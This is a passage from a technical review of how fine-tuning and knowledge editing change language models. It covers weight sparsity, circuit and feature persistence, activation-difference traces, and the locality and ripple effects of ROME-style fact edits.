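A stronger test is to train again from the start and allow only the selected weights to change. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for two algorithms. The restricted models scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones, 41.9 against 40.3 on average with one algorithm and 72.2 against 69.8 with the other. Every weight in the restricted models was also within 0.0001 of its value in the fully trained ones. This is weak evidence that the two versions learned the same changes, since the table above shows that 94 to 98 per cent of weights may move less than that from their starting values. The experiment also lacked an important control, which was to train a random set of the same number of weights.

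Yu and colleagues ran on-policy distillation in full and recorded which weights changed by more than 0.00001. They then used this list as a mask, so that a second run could change only those weights. A third run used a random mask that allowed the same number of weights to change. The scores are each run's best on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, on which the starting model scores about 26.8 per cent.

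| Weights allowed to change | Best score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.52% | 100% |
| Learned mask | 35.10% | 95% |
| Random mask of the same size | 32.92% | 70% |

The learned mask was better than the random one, and the order was the same for a vision-language model (55.72, 54.24 and 52.30 per cent). But a random selection still achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement, so most of the gain did not depend on finding particular weights. Yu and colleagues drew only one random mask for each model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

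The random mask was also at a disadvantage. Most of its weights had kept their BF16 values in the full run, often because they were too large for small steps to register. A fairer control would use random weights with the same distribution of sizes as those in the learned mask. Without that control, the learned mask might have done better because its weights can move easily, rather than because they matter for mathematics.

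Zhu and colleagues used only the original model to choose which weights to train. When they trained only small or non-principal weights, about 70 per cent of the model, the run followed the course of full training more closely than when they trained the same number of weights chosen at random. Training only the principal weights worked worst. A researcher can therefore predict something about where reinforcement learning will act without knowing the task. This can save computation, but it is again a fact about the model rather than the task.

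Older studies measured how few of the changes a model needs to keep. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model by current standards, on 13 classification tasks. They then searched for a small set of weights to graft, which meant copying their new values into the original model and leaving its other weights unchanged. Grafting 0.01 per cent of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy. Grafting the weights that had changed most worked much less well than grafting the ones found by the search, so the size of a change was a poor guide to its importance.

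Grafting comes closer to testing mechanisms than counting changed weights does, because it checks what those weights do. However, it worked with plain gradient descent but failed with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, unless the researchers penalized the total movement of the weights. The 2023 result shows that a small graft can exist, but gives little reason to expect one in a large language model after ordinary training.

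### Layers and directions

Besides counting changed weights, researchers can look for concentration by measuring which layers' outputs change most. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, did this for 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Billa ran the same 290 texts through each model before and after training and compared the model's internal vectors at seven depths. In 189 of 190 runs under standard training, the change grew towards the output. The final layer accounted for 42 per cent of the total change in BERT-base and 99 per cent in GPT-2.

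Later layers often receive larger updates, which might explain the concentration. To check, Billa rescaled every step so that each layer's weights moved by the same proportion. The concentration remained in 10 of 12 cases for models whose layers run their two main parts one after the other, but in only 2 of 8 for models that run them side by side. So it has more than one cause, and the causes vary with the model's design and the training objective. The concentration is compatible with the even spread of changed weights that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because even a uniform change in the weights can build up along the residual stream towards the output.

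A LoRA update usually changes every entry of a matrix, so it is more useful to measure the update in directions than in weights. For an input x, the adapter adds BAx to the layer's output. With rank r, this addition is always a combination of the r columns of B, but *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) notes that it acts in the full residual stream. Each column can change every coordinate of the stream, so a low rank limits the number of directions without confining the change to one part of the model.

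*Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) introduces Learned-Basis LoRA to examine whether some output directions matter more than others. The method first trains an ordinary adapter for a short warm-up. It then takes a set of perpendicular directions, U, that spans the columns of B, so that B = UC for some smaller matrix C. The controls replace this U with either a random one or one made from the directions in which the original model's activations vary most on the task. Like a random mask, these controls test whether any restriction of that size would work.

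*Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) describes a related experiment on Llama-3.2-1B that kept the adapter's two outer matrices fixed and trained only a 16 by 16 core between them. One version took its output directions from an earlier, unrestricted adapter and its input directions from the original weights, and the other did the reverse. The version with output directions from the earlier adapter scored 7.31 points higher on a formatting task, but the experiment detected no difference on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The choice of directions may therefore matter more for some tasks than for others.

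On-policy distillation also concentrates its effect in a few directions, which describe the useful part of the update better than a list of weights does. Yu and colleagues split each matrix's update into components, each pairing one input direction with one output direction. They kept the largest 1 per cent, scaled these up to the size of the whole update, and discarded the rest. The resulting model scored 41.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.4 for the full update and 29.2 before training. The same treatment reduced a supervised model's score to 1.7 per cent, though the scaling may have caused some of that drop, because the supervised update was about 17 times as large.

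### From changed weights to changed mechanisms

A sparse update can still reach every part of a network. If training changed 17 per cent of all weights, spread evenly, a neuron (a single unit in a layer) with 4,096 incoming weights would have about 700 of them changed, and the chance that none would change is practically zero. The bands that Zhu and colleagues found mean that some neurons change more than others, but nearly every matrix contains changes, so sparsity alone is no reason to think that most mechanisms stay intact.

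The hypothesis also predicts that training on narrow data changes fewer weights than training on broad data, but the evidence for this is thin. Among the models that Zhu and colleagues examined, training on only maths or only code changed 46 to 55 per cent of the weights in three models. Training on a mix of maths, code, science, puzzles and instructions changed 62 per cent in a model that started from the same checkpoint. This is the predicted order, but the mixed run lasted for more than 3,000 steps, and longer runs change more weights. In a closer comparison by Yu and colleagues, two distillation runs with the same teacher and different datasets both changed about 30 per cent. Neither comparison varies only the breadth of the data.

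Small changes can also have large side effects. In Verma's 14-billion-weight model, where no weight crossed the 1 per cent threshold, training on maths reduced AIME accuracy from 46 to 22 per cent when the model reasoned at length before answering. A model of similar size trained with LoRA stayed at 47 per cent. As in the three-weight example, the effect of an update depends on what the changed weights do together.

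If sparse updates were separate modules, we should be able to combine them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparsity Curse* by merging two models that had each learned maths by reinforcement learning from the same starting point. Every standard merging method they tried produced a model that performed worse than the two did on average, whereas merging two supervised models produced one that performed better than their average. The two reinforcement learning updates were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Runs may therefore change many of the same weights in unrelated ways, even when they learn the same subject.

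If fine-tuning leaves all of a component's weights exactly the same, the component still computes the same function of its inputs. In Verma's LoRA run, this was true of the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, although the output layer's inputs came from layers that did change. Changed weights are less conclusive, since the circuit they belong to may still work as before.

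## Measuring whether circuits and features change

To test whether a circuit still works as before, researchers compare what its parts do in the original and fine-tuned models. In a transformer, these parts are mainly the many attention heads in each layer, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector at each token separately. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fine-tuning left existing mechanisms largely in place. Later work has found much more change, but it has also measured change in different ways.

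### Four ways to compare mechanisms

Activation patching tests whether a component matters for a task. Suppose a model reads that the apple is in Box F and the computer is in Box Q, and then has to complete "Box F contains the". The researcher also runs the model on a prompt with different objects and boxes, copies one component's output from that run into the first, and measures how much the probability of "apple" falls. A large fall means that the component carried information the answer depends on. A small fall is harder to interpret, because another component may have acted as a backup.

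Circuit discovery applies such tests across the whole network, treating components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It keeps the nodes or edges whose effect exceeds a threshold. Testing every edge is slow, so many methods estimate the effects from gradients instead. Researchers then check the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they disable everything outside the circuit. A faithful circuit can still leave out backup components, and its size depends on the threshold.

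Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features instead of components. A layer usually stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and ideally each direction stands for one feature. Researchers can then see which features fine-tuning switched on or off. However, a dictionary made for the original model has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning creates. A tiny change can also push a feature across the threshold at which it counts as active.

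The simplest method is subtraction. Researchers give both models the same text and compute

δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original,

where h is the residual stream at one layer and token. This requires no dictionary and no particular task. But it doesn't reveal which component produced the difference, or whether later layers make any use of it.

### Early evidence that mechanisms survive

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used small transformers and artificial tasks, so they knew what each model had learned. In one experiment, they trained models to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

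The fine-tuned models seem to have learned what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, a removable part that transforms the output of an old mechanism that still works underneath. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a's, while accuracy on the new task fell. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could also still recover the number of a's after fine-tuning.

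They found something similar in small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. At the start of this last round, one fine-tuned model and a control that had never been trained on stories with twists both included them in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model included twists in 56 per cent and the control in 31 per cent, although the control had caught up by step 3,000. Quick relearning is weaker evidence than pruning because it may only mean that the weights are close to their old values, as the work on adaptation speed showed.

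The wrapper is a good example of an update that is local in mechanisms, but it depended on the training conditions. The old ability to count the letter a was useful for the new task only because the data contained a shortcut. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut, the model's attention shifted away from a.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied this question in a real language model, Llama-7B, using the task with objects in boxes. Given prompts that each described seven boxes, Llama-7B named the right object 66 per cent of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, scored 82 per cent. A third version, Vicuna-7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on conversations, scored 67 per cent.

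The circuit they found in Llama-7B has 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group gathers information about the sentence structure, and the second computes the position of the correct object. The third passes that position to the last token, where the fourth uses it to fetch the object. With all other heads disabled, this circuit matched the accuracy of the full Llama-7B model. The same 72 heads recovered 97 per cent of Vicuna's accuracy and 88 to 89 per cent of the arithmetic models', while random sets of heads recovered almost none.

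Prakash and colleagues then searched for the circuit from scratch in the arithmetic models and found 175 heads in each. In the LoRA model, Goat-7B, these included 54 of the original 72. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old circuit and adds components to it. Some of this growth may come from the search, which started with the 90 strongest heads in Llama-7B but the 200 strongest in Goat-7B, then removed those that contributed little. The larger circuit also scored 77 per cent in the original Llama-7B, better than the whole model, so at least some of the "added" heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning.

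To find the source of the improvement, they copied activations from one model to the other while both read the same prompt. Giving Llama-7B the outputs of a fine-tuned model's object-fetching heads raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, so the two models must represent the information in compatible ways. It is less clear whether the change happened in these heads, because they come last in the circuit and their outputs include any improvement made by earlier parts.

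Nobody trained these models on boxes, so the rise from 66 to 82 per cent is a beneficial side effect of training on arithmetic. The mechanism stayed recognizable, but the models' behaviour changed well outside the topic of the training data.

### Circuits that reorganize during training

The box experiment tested a general ability that Llama-7B already had. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that fine-tuning is often used instead to teach a model something it does badly. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights on five kinds of maths problem, such as continuing a sequence or finding a least common multiple. In the main experiments, accuracy ranged from about 16 to 40 per cent before training and was usually above 80 per cent afterwards.

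Wang and colleagues built their circuits from the strongest 5 per cent of edges. The nodes stayed much the same from one checkpoint to the next, while the proportion of edges that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the proportion of nodes. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, since a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. The edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and these changes were useful for deciding where to add LoRA capacity. When they gave more capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on one addition and subtraction task reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when they chose the five layers at random.

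Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, measuring them 20 times in each of ten passes through the data. Their components are individual weight matrices within attention heads and MLPs. To measure how far a circuit has moved, they define a Circuit Distance,

CD = Σ |I′(i → j) − I(i → j)|,

where I(i → j) is the effect of the connection from component i to component j in the original model, I′ is its effect after some fine-tuning, and the sum covers all connections. The effect of a connection is the absolute change in the model's output scores when the researchers patch it. They also rescale the distance so that tasks with larger effects can be compared with tasks that have smaller ones.

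Circuits changed in every task. To test tasks that Mistral-7B could already do, Chen and colleagues selected 500 examples it answered correctly, so its starting accuracy was 100 per cent. The distances below are in units of 0.00001.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Distance for attention | Distance for MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pronouns to their subjects ("girls … themselves") | Below 40% | 1.89 | 0.98 |
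| Arithmetic | Below 40% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Boolean logic | Below 40% | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Resolving ambiguous sentences | 100% | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Judging sentiment | 100% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 100% | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Attention moved further than the MLPs in every row but the last, and about two and a half times as far in arithmetic. Both moved less when the model had already mastered the task, but they still moved. Accuracy on the three mastered tasks fell by 3 to 7 points, though it could not have risen.

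In most experiments the models also trained on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, to preserve their general abilities. This extra training doesn't explain the migration, since in a pattern-copying task the distance for attention was 1.43 without a second task and 1.45 with one. Increasing the training data from 500 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to how far circuits moved.

Chen and colleagues suggest that attention handles skills, such as copying a pattern, while MLPs store knowledge, which is harder to move because MLPs have many more weights. In two tests of factual recall, the distance for MLPs was only 0.41 and 0.46. The researchers conclude that a circuit found before training does not reliably predict where training will change the model, which matters for methods that freeze everything outside that circuit.

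The gap between attention and MLPs calls for caution because the formula, as written, adds up connections instead of averaging them, and attention has far more components. Each head can contribute four matrices, while the MLP in a layer contributes two. Attention could therefore score higher even if its individual connections changed no more than those in the MLPs.

The other reason is noise. Chen and colleagues measured how similar two circuits are when they come from different random fifths of the same data. In the six experiments above, the rank correlation between the two was 0.45 to 0.85 for attention and 0.66 to 0.95 for MLPs. These errors add to the distance instead of canceling out, because the formula uses absolute differences. Two measurements of an unchanged model would therefore probably show some distance, and more for attention than for MLPs. Attention also seemed to change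 most on the tasks where its circuits were noisiest. The general finding that connections reorganize is more secure, since Wang and colleagues found it with other models and another method.

### Traces on unrelated text

A circuit study starts from a task, so it can miss changes that the researcher didn't think to look for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of base and fine-tuned models on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, on subjects such as baking cakes. Six had learned to play a guessing game about a secret word, six came from research on emergent misalignment, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of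 numbers.

For each model, they ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the original and fine-tuned versions and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these average differences using Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that makes the model output related words. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top words included "culinary". Steering adds a scaled-up difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text. With steering, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about baking.

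An AI agent based on GPT-5 used these results to try to work out what the model's training had been about. It identified the general topic or purpose in 91 per cent of cases when it could also ask the models up to five questions, and in 82 per cent when it could ask none. The best agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. Agents had more trouble recovering finer details, earning high marks for 30 per cent of the models when they had the activation differences and 1 per cent when they had chat alone.

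The trace also affects what the models predict. In three fine-tuned models, Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original model. This made all three worse at predicting their own fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that what fine-tuning had added along this direction only hurt their predictions of such text. The third, a small Gemma model, did not improve on ordinary text, perhaps because its activations had changed so much that any replacement was disruptive.

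The three-weight model predicts this. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely everywhere. The training data contain no other subjects, so nothing penalizes the model for using baking words where they don't belong. Mixing in ordinary text adds that penalty. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the trace, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer identify the topic reliably. However, some models, especially a small Llama, then learned the false facts less well.

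On this measure, narrow data changed the models more than broad data did, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. General chat training left little or no readable trace in the activations. However, a trace in the activations may not show up in behaviour. Agents that could only chat with the models usually failed to guess the topic, so the models' ordinary answers must often have revealed little about it.

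### Changes in features and layers

Activations can look almost unchanged and still differ in their features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, school maths, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra compared each fine-tuned model with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity stayed at 0.96 or above for the activations, but for the features from a sparse autoencoder with 262,144 entries it fell to 0.557 in a late layer after training on the sentence-pair task.

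A cosine of 0.96 is compatible with a similarity of 0.557. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and the difference between two vectors of equal length at that angle is 28 per cent of their length, which is easily enough to switch some features on or off. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed a good deal, but a similarity of 0.557 doesn't mean that nearly half of the model's features have changed their function.

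Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disrupted features unrelated to the task. In the late layer, features about computer code made up four of the ten disrupted features (40 per cent) after training on sentence pairs, and five of the 20 (25 per cent) after training on maths. The totals are small because Chopra took only the ten most affected features for each unusually disruptive direction of change. Small numbers also weaken the finding that safety training acts mainly on early layers, which rests on three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

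Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared whole layers in Mistral-7B and in OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used published models that had been trained on broad, general instruction data. One of their measures is how closely two models match in which inputs they represent as similar. In the largest OLMo2 model, this measure stayed above 0.98 through most layers, then dropped to about 0.94 at the end. Attention weights also changed most in the final layers, consistent with Billa's measurements.

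Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned models and found tiny effects. In one example, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. A separate experiment on school maths gave a clearer result. Training LoRA adapters only in an upper-middle block of the 7-billion-weight model gave 37.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 per cent for adapters in every layer. So the layers that change most may not be the best ones to train.

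### Why the studies disagree

The results are easier to reconcile once we know which inputs each study used and what it counted as a change.

| Study | Fine-tuning data | Inputs for the comparison | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues (counting) | A new counting task | The old counting task | Neurons that hide the old ability |
| Prakash and colleagues | Arithmetic or conversations | Objects in boxes | Heads inside or outside the circuit |
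| Wang and colleagues | One kind of maths problem | The same kind of problem | Edges inside or outside the circuit |
| Chen and colleagues | One task, usually with science questions | The same task | Strength of every edge |
| Minder and colleagues | One narrow subject | Unrelated text | Average activations |
| Chopra | One task | The same task | Sparse features |
| Zhao and colleagues | General instructions | Standard benchmarks | Whole layers |

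The same change to a circuit can look small or large depending on the unit of comparison. Suppose that head P affects head R with a strength of 0.9. After fine-tuning, that strength falls to 0.6, and a third head, Q, now affects R with a strength of 0.3. If heads need a strength of at least 0.2 to count as part of the circuit, the old circuit is intact and has gained one head, much as Prakash and colleagues describe. The Circuit Distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, two thirds of the original effect, which looks like a large migration. Both descriptions are correct. Counting heads is more useful for asking whether the old mechanism survives, and Circuit Distance is more useful for asking whether it still accounts for the whole effect.

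Task difficulty explains another part of the disagreement. A model that already tracks objects well can improve by using its existing circuit better, while a model that gets most sums wrong may have no suitable circuit to improve. The table of distances fits this idea, since attention changed less in tasks the model had already mastered than in the others. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the circuits for the mastered tasks changed even though those tasks required no improvement.

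When judging side effects, the most important choice is which inputs to compare the models on. If a model's arithmetic circuit changes during training on arithmetic, that may be the intended effect, and it doesn't show that any other circuit changed. Chopra's similarities have the same limitation, because they come from new examples of the training task. A firm that wants to know whether training on legal letters affected anything else would learn little from comparing the original and fine-tuned models on legal letters. The comparison by Minder and colleagues is more relevant to the firm, and it gives the strongest evidence here that a narrow update can affect a model on inputs far from the subject of its training.

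## Checking the side effects of editing a single fact

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. Its side effects are easier to recognize than those of ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can work out much of what should change from that fact, while a firm that trains a model on legal letters can't list everything that should change. Researchers often insert false facts like this one because the new answer then clearly comes from the edit.

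Facts may be an unusually easy case. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that editing research has focused on facts because they are simple to define and score, which leaves open whether other kinds of learning are as local.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Eiffel Tower", "is located in" and "Paris". It is a locate-and-edit method, meaning it relies on a search for the layers where the model recalls facts and then changes one matrix there.

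The search, called causal tracing, is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activation at one token and layer, and measure how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.

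Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject had a strong average effect over 1,000 facts, and this effect depended on the MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues inferred that these MLPs look up facts about the subject. They treated the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. Its input is a key k that identifies the subject, and its output v = Wk is a value that encodes the model's stored information about that subject.

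The edit also takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\* for the Eiffel Tower by averaging the MLP's internal activations at the end of the name over a sample of texts.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes "Rome" likely after the prompt. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", and the weights stay fixed during this search.
3. Change W so that the key k\* returns v\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

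The last step has an exact solution,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where C summarizes the keys that the layer receives in ordinary text. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. It generally changes every entry of W but leaves every other matrix in the model alone.

The same formula shows where side effects come from. For another subject with key k, the output of the edited matrix changes by

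(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction on the right is 1 for the Eiffel Tower. If it were 0.3 for the Louvre, the Louvre would receive 30 per cent of the change meant for the tower. The formula closely resembles the inner-product formula for gradient steps, with keys in place of gradients. The edit changes only one weight matrix, but whether its effect on behaviour stays local depends on how much the keys overlap.

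### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers usually score an edit in three ways. Reliability is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generality is whether it still gives that answer when the wording changes, as in "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to". Locality, also called specificity, is whether answers about other subjects stay the same.

Meng and colleagues built a test set of 21,919 false facts, CounterFact, to measure all three. Each score is the percentage of prompts for which the model gives the right one of two answers a higher probability. For the Eiffel Tower, "Rome" must beat "Paris". For neighbouring subjects that really are in Paris, such as the Louvre, "Paris" must beat "Rome". These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights:

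| | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning on one false statement made the model rank the new answer above the correct one for about nine in ten neighbouring subjects. Limiting the weight changes prevented most of that damage, but the model often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was reworded. ROME was the only one of the three methods that did well on all the scores, though it lowered the locality score by about 4 points.

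Locality scores from different studies are hard to compare. The unedited model scores 83.0 here because it gets some of the original facts wrong. Other studies count how many of the model's earlier answers stay the same after editing, so an unedited model scores 100. Scores also depend on the questions. Meng and colleagues found that zsRE, an older question set, detects little damage because its unrelated questions cover a huge range of facts, and damage is most likely among related subjects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edited versions of Gemma 3 scored about 96 on standard locality but only 17 to 20 on a stricter measure.

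### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

A ripple effect is a change that an edit causes in other facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) used the term for changes that follow logically from the edit, and later work also uses it for unwanted changes. The paper introduced six tests of what should change and what should stay the same. Here are five of them applied to the Eiffel Tower, along with CounterFact's test of neighbouring subjects.

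| Question after the edit | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy (changed) | Logical rules, such as a city lying within a country |
| Which river flows through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber (changed) | Combining the edit with a fact about Rome |
| Which city has the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome (changed) | Reaching the edit through another subject |
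| Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome (changed) | Other names for the subject |
| When did the Eiffel Tower open? | 1889 (unchanged) | Other facts about the subject |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris (unchanged) | Neighbouring subjects |

The sixth test applies to relations with several answers. For example, giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not remove the existing ones.

Changes in the first four rows are consequences a correct edit should have. If a model still places the tower in France, its edit is incomplete and doesn't count as more local. Changes in the last two rows are side effects and count against locality. Like temperature in the weather station example, the tower's country changes only because something it depends on changed, while Rome remains in Italy.

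Some cases have no clear answer. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome could mean that someone moved it there, in which case it still opened at a world's fair in Paris, or that it had always stood in Rome, in which case that part of its history would have to change too. The edit request doesn't specify which is meant, so a fair test has to leave such questions out or settle them beforehand.

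Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the edited model suggested a train to Rome, and it placed the tower across from the Vatican. However, a post on the forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome?*, reports that such edits worked only when the prompt contained the subject's name. The model talked about the Colosseum when asked about a tower in Rome without that name, and it still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris when the prompt was about Paris. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing both "the tower is in Rome" and "Rome has the tower" takes two edits.

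Another edit in the post made GPT-2 claim that cheese comes from cow dung instead of milk. The edit had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it made "milk" less likely for "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda", which have different meanings from "cheese". These tests were informal, and their results varied with the wording of the prompts.

Cohen and colleagues tested the consequences of edits more systematically with RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits. Three popular editing methods usually changed the target fact but often failed to update facts that followed from it. Larger models did better, while edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. The most successful approach stated the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models did worst on questions that combine the edit with another fact, and performance fell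 further as the number of steps grew.

Standard locality tests can also miss unwanted changes. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then asked where Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". CounterFact would not detect this, because its questions about other subjects don't mention the edited one. It also compares the probabilities of only two words, so it would miss a rise in the probability of "Vatican".

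To catch such effects, they put the edited statement before every locality question. The unedited model also did worse on these prefixed questions, perhaps because it tends to repeat recent words, so a fair test compares the edited and unedited models on the same prefixed questions.

| GPT-J | Standard question | Edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 0.79 | 0.54 |
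| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |

MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. ROME loses 4 points of locality on the standard questions and 30 points when the prompt mentions the edited subject. The second condition is realistic, because someone who uses an edited model to write about the Louvre is likely to mention the Louvre in the prompt.

### Ripples within an entity and beyond it

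Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, edited facts in GPT-J with five methods and checked both the related facts that should change and those that should not. If an edit changes a footballer's team, for example, his league may need to change too, but his nationality should not. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed took their new values, while 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

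The second figure is much worse than one would expect from ROME's locality score on CounterFact. Huang and colleagues checked facts more closely tied to the edit, and they counted whether the model's answer was right instead of comparing the probabilities of two words. GLAME, a method that uses a graph of related facts, had the best rate on both measures (68.2 and 54.5 per cent), so a method can get better at making wanted changes without getting worse at locality.

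Edits were also more likely to damage facts whose keys were close to the edited key, as the ROME formula would predict. This was a correlation across existing facts, and Huang and colleagues did not vary the closeness experimentally. They designed a method, joint neighbourhood optimization, that jointly plans new values for all the facts around an edit. It limits changes more strictly where a key lies near one that should stay the same, and rejects the edit if the planned values still don't produce the right answers. On RippleEdits, the method improved their measures of both wanted change and preservation by at least 7.0 per cent.

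An edit can also have unwanted ripple effects on facts about entirely different subjects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that most ripple effects come from correlations in the model's internal representations, rather than from links a person would draw between the facts. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes ripples within an entity, such as a changed answer about a person's occupation after an edit to their birthplace, from ripples in hidden space, where an edit about politics might alter an answer about music.

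Their method, CLaRE, estimates the size of a ripple before the edit. It runs the model on two facts and records the residual stream at the last token of each subject, in the deepest of the layers that causal tracing marks as important. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ),

so a high score means that the model represents the facts in similar ways. Baser and colleagues calculated this for 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair, and measured how much the model's output scores changed for the other. They compared CLaRE with GradSim, an earlier method that uses the similarity of the facts' gradients. The table gives rank correlations with the size of the change after ROME edits, where 1 would mean a perfectly predicted order.

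| Model | CLaRE | GradSim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.39 |

CLaRE also did better with the other four editing methods tested, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. ROME writes to one layer, and its effect on another fact depends on how much the two facts' keys overlap there. Similarity at a nearby layer is therefore probably closer to the quantity that matters than the gradients in the first-order formula for side effects, since ROME does not take a gradient step on all the weights.

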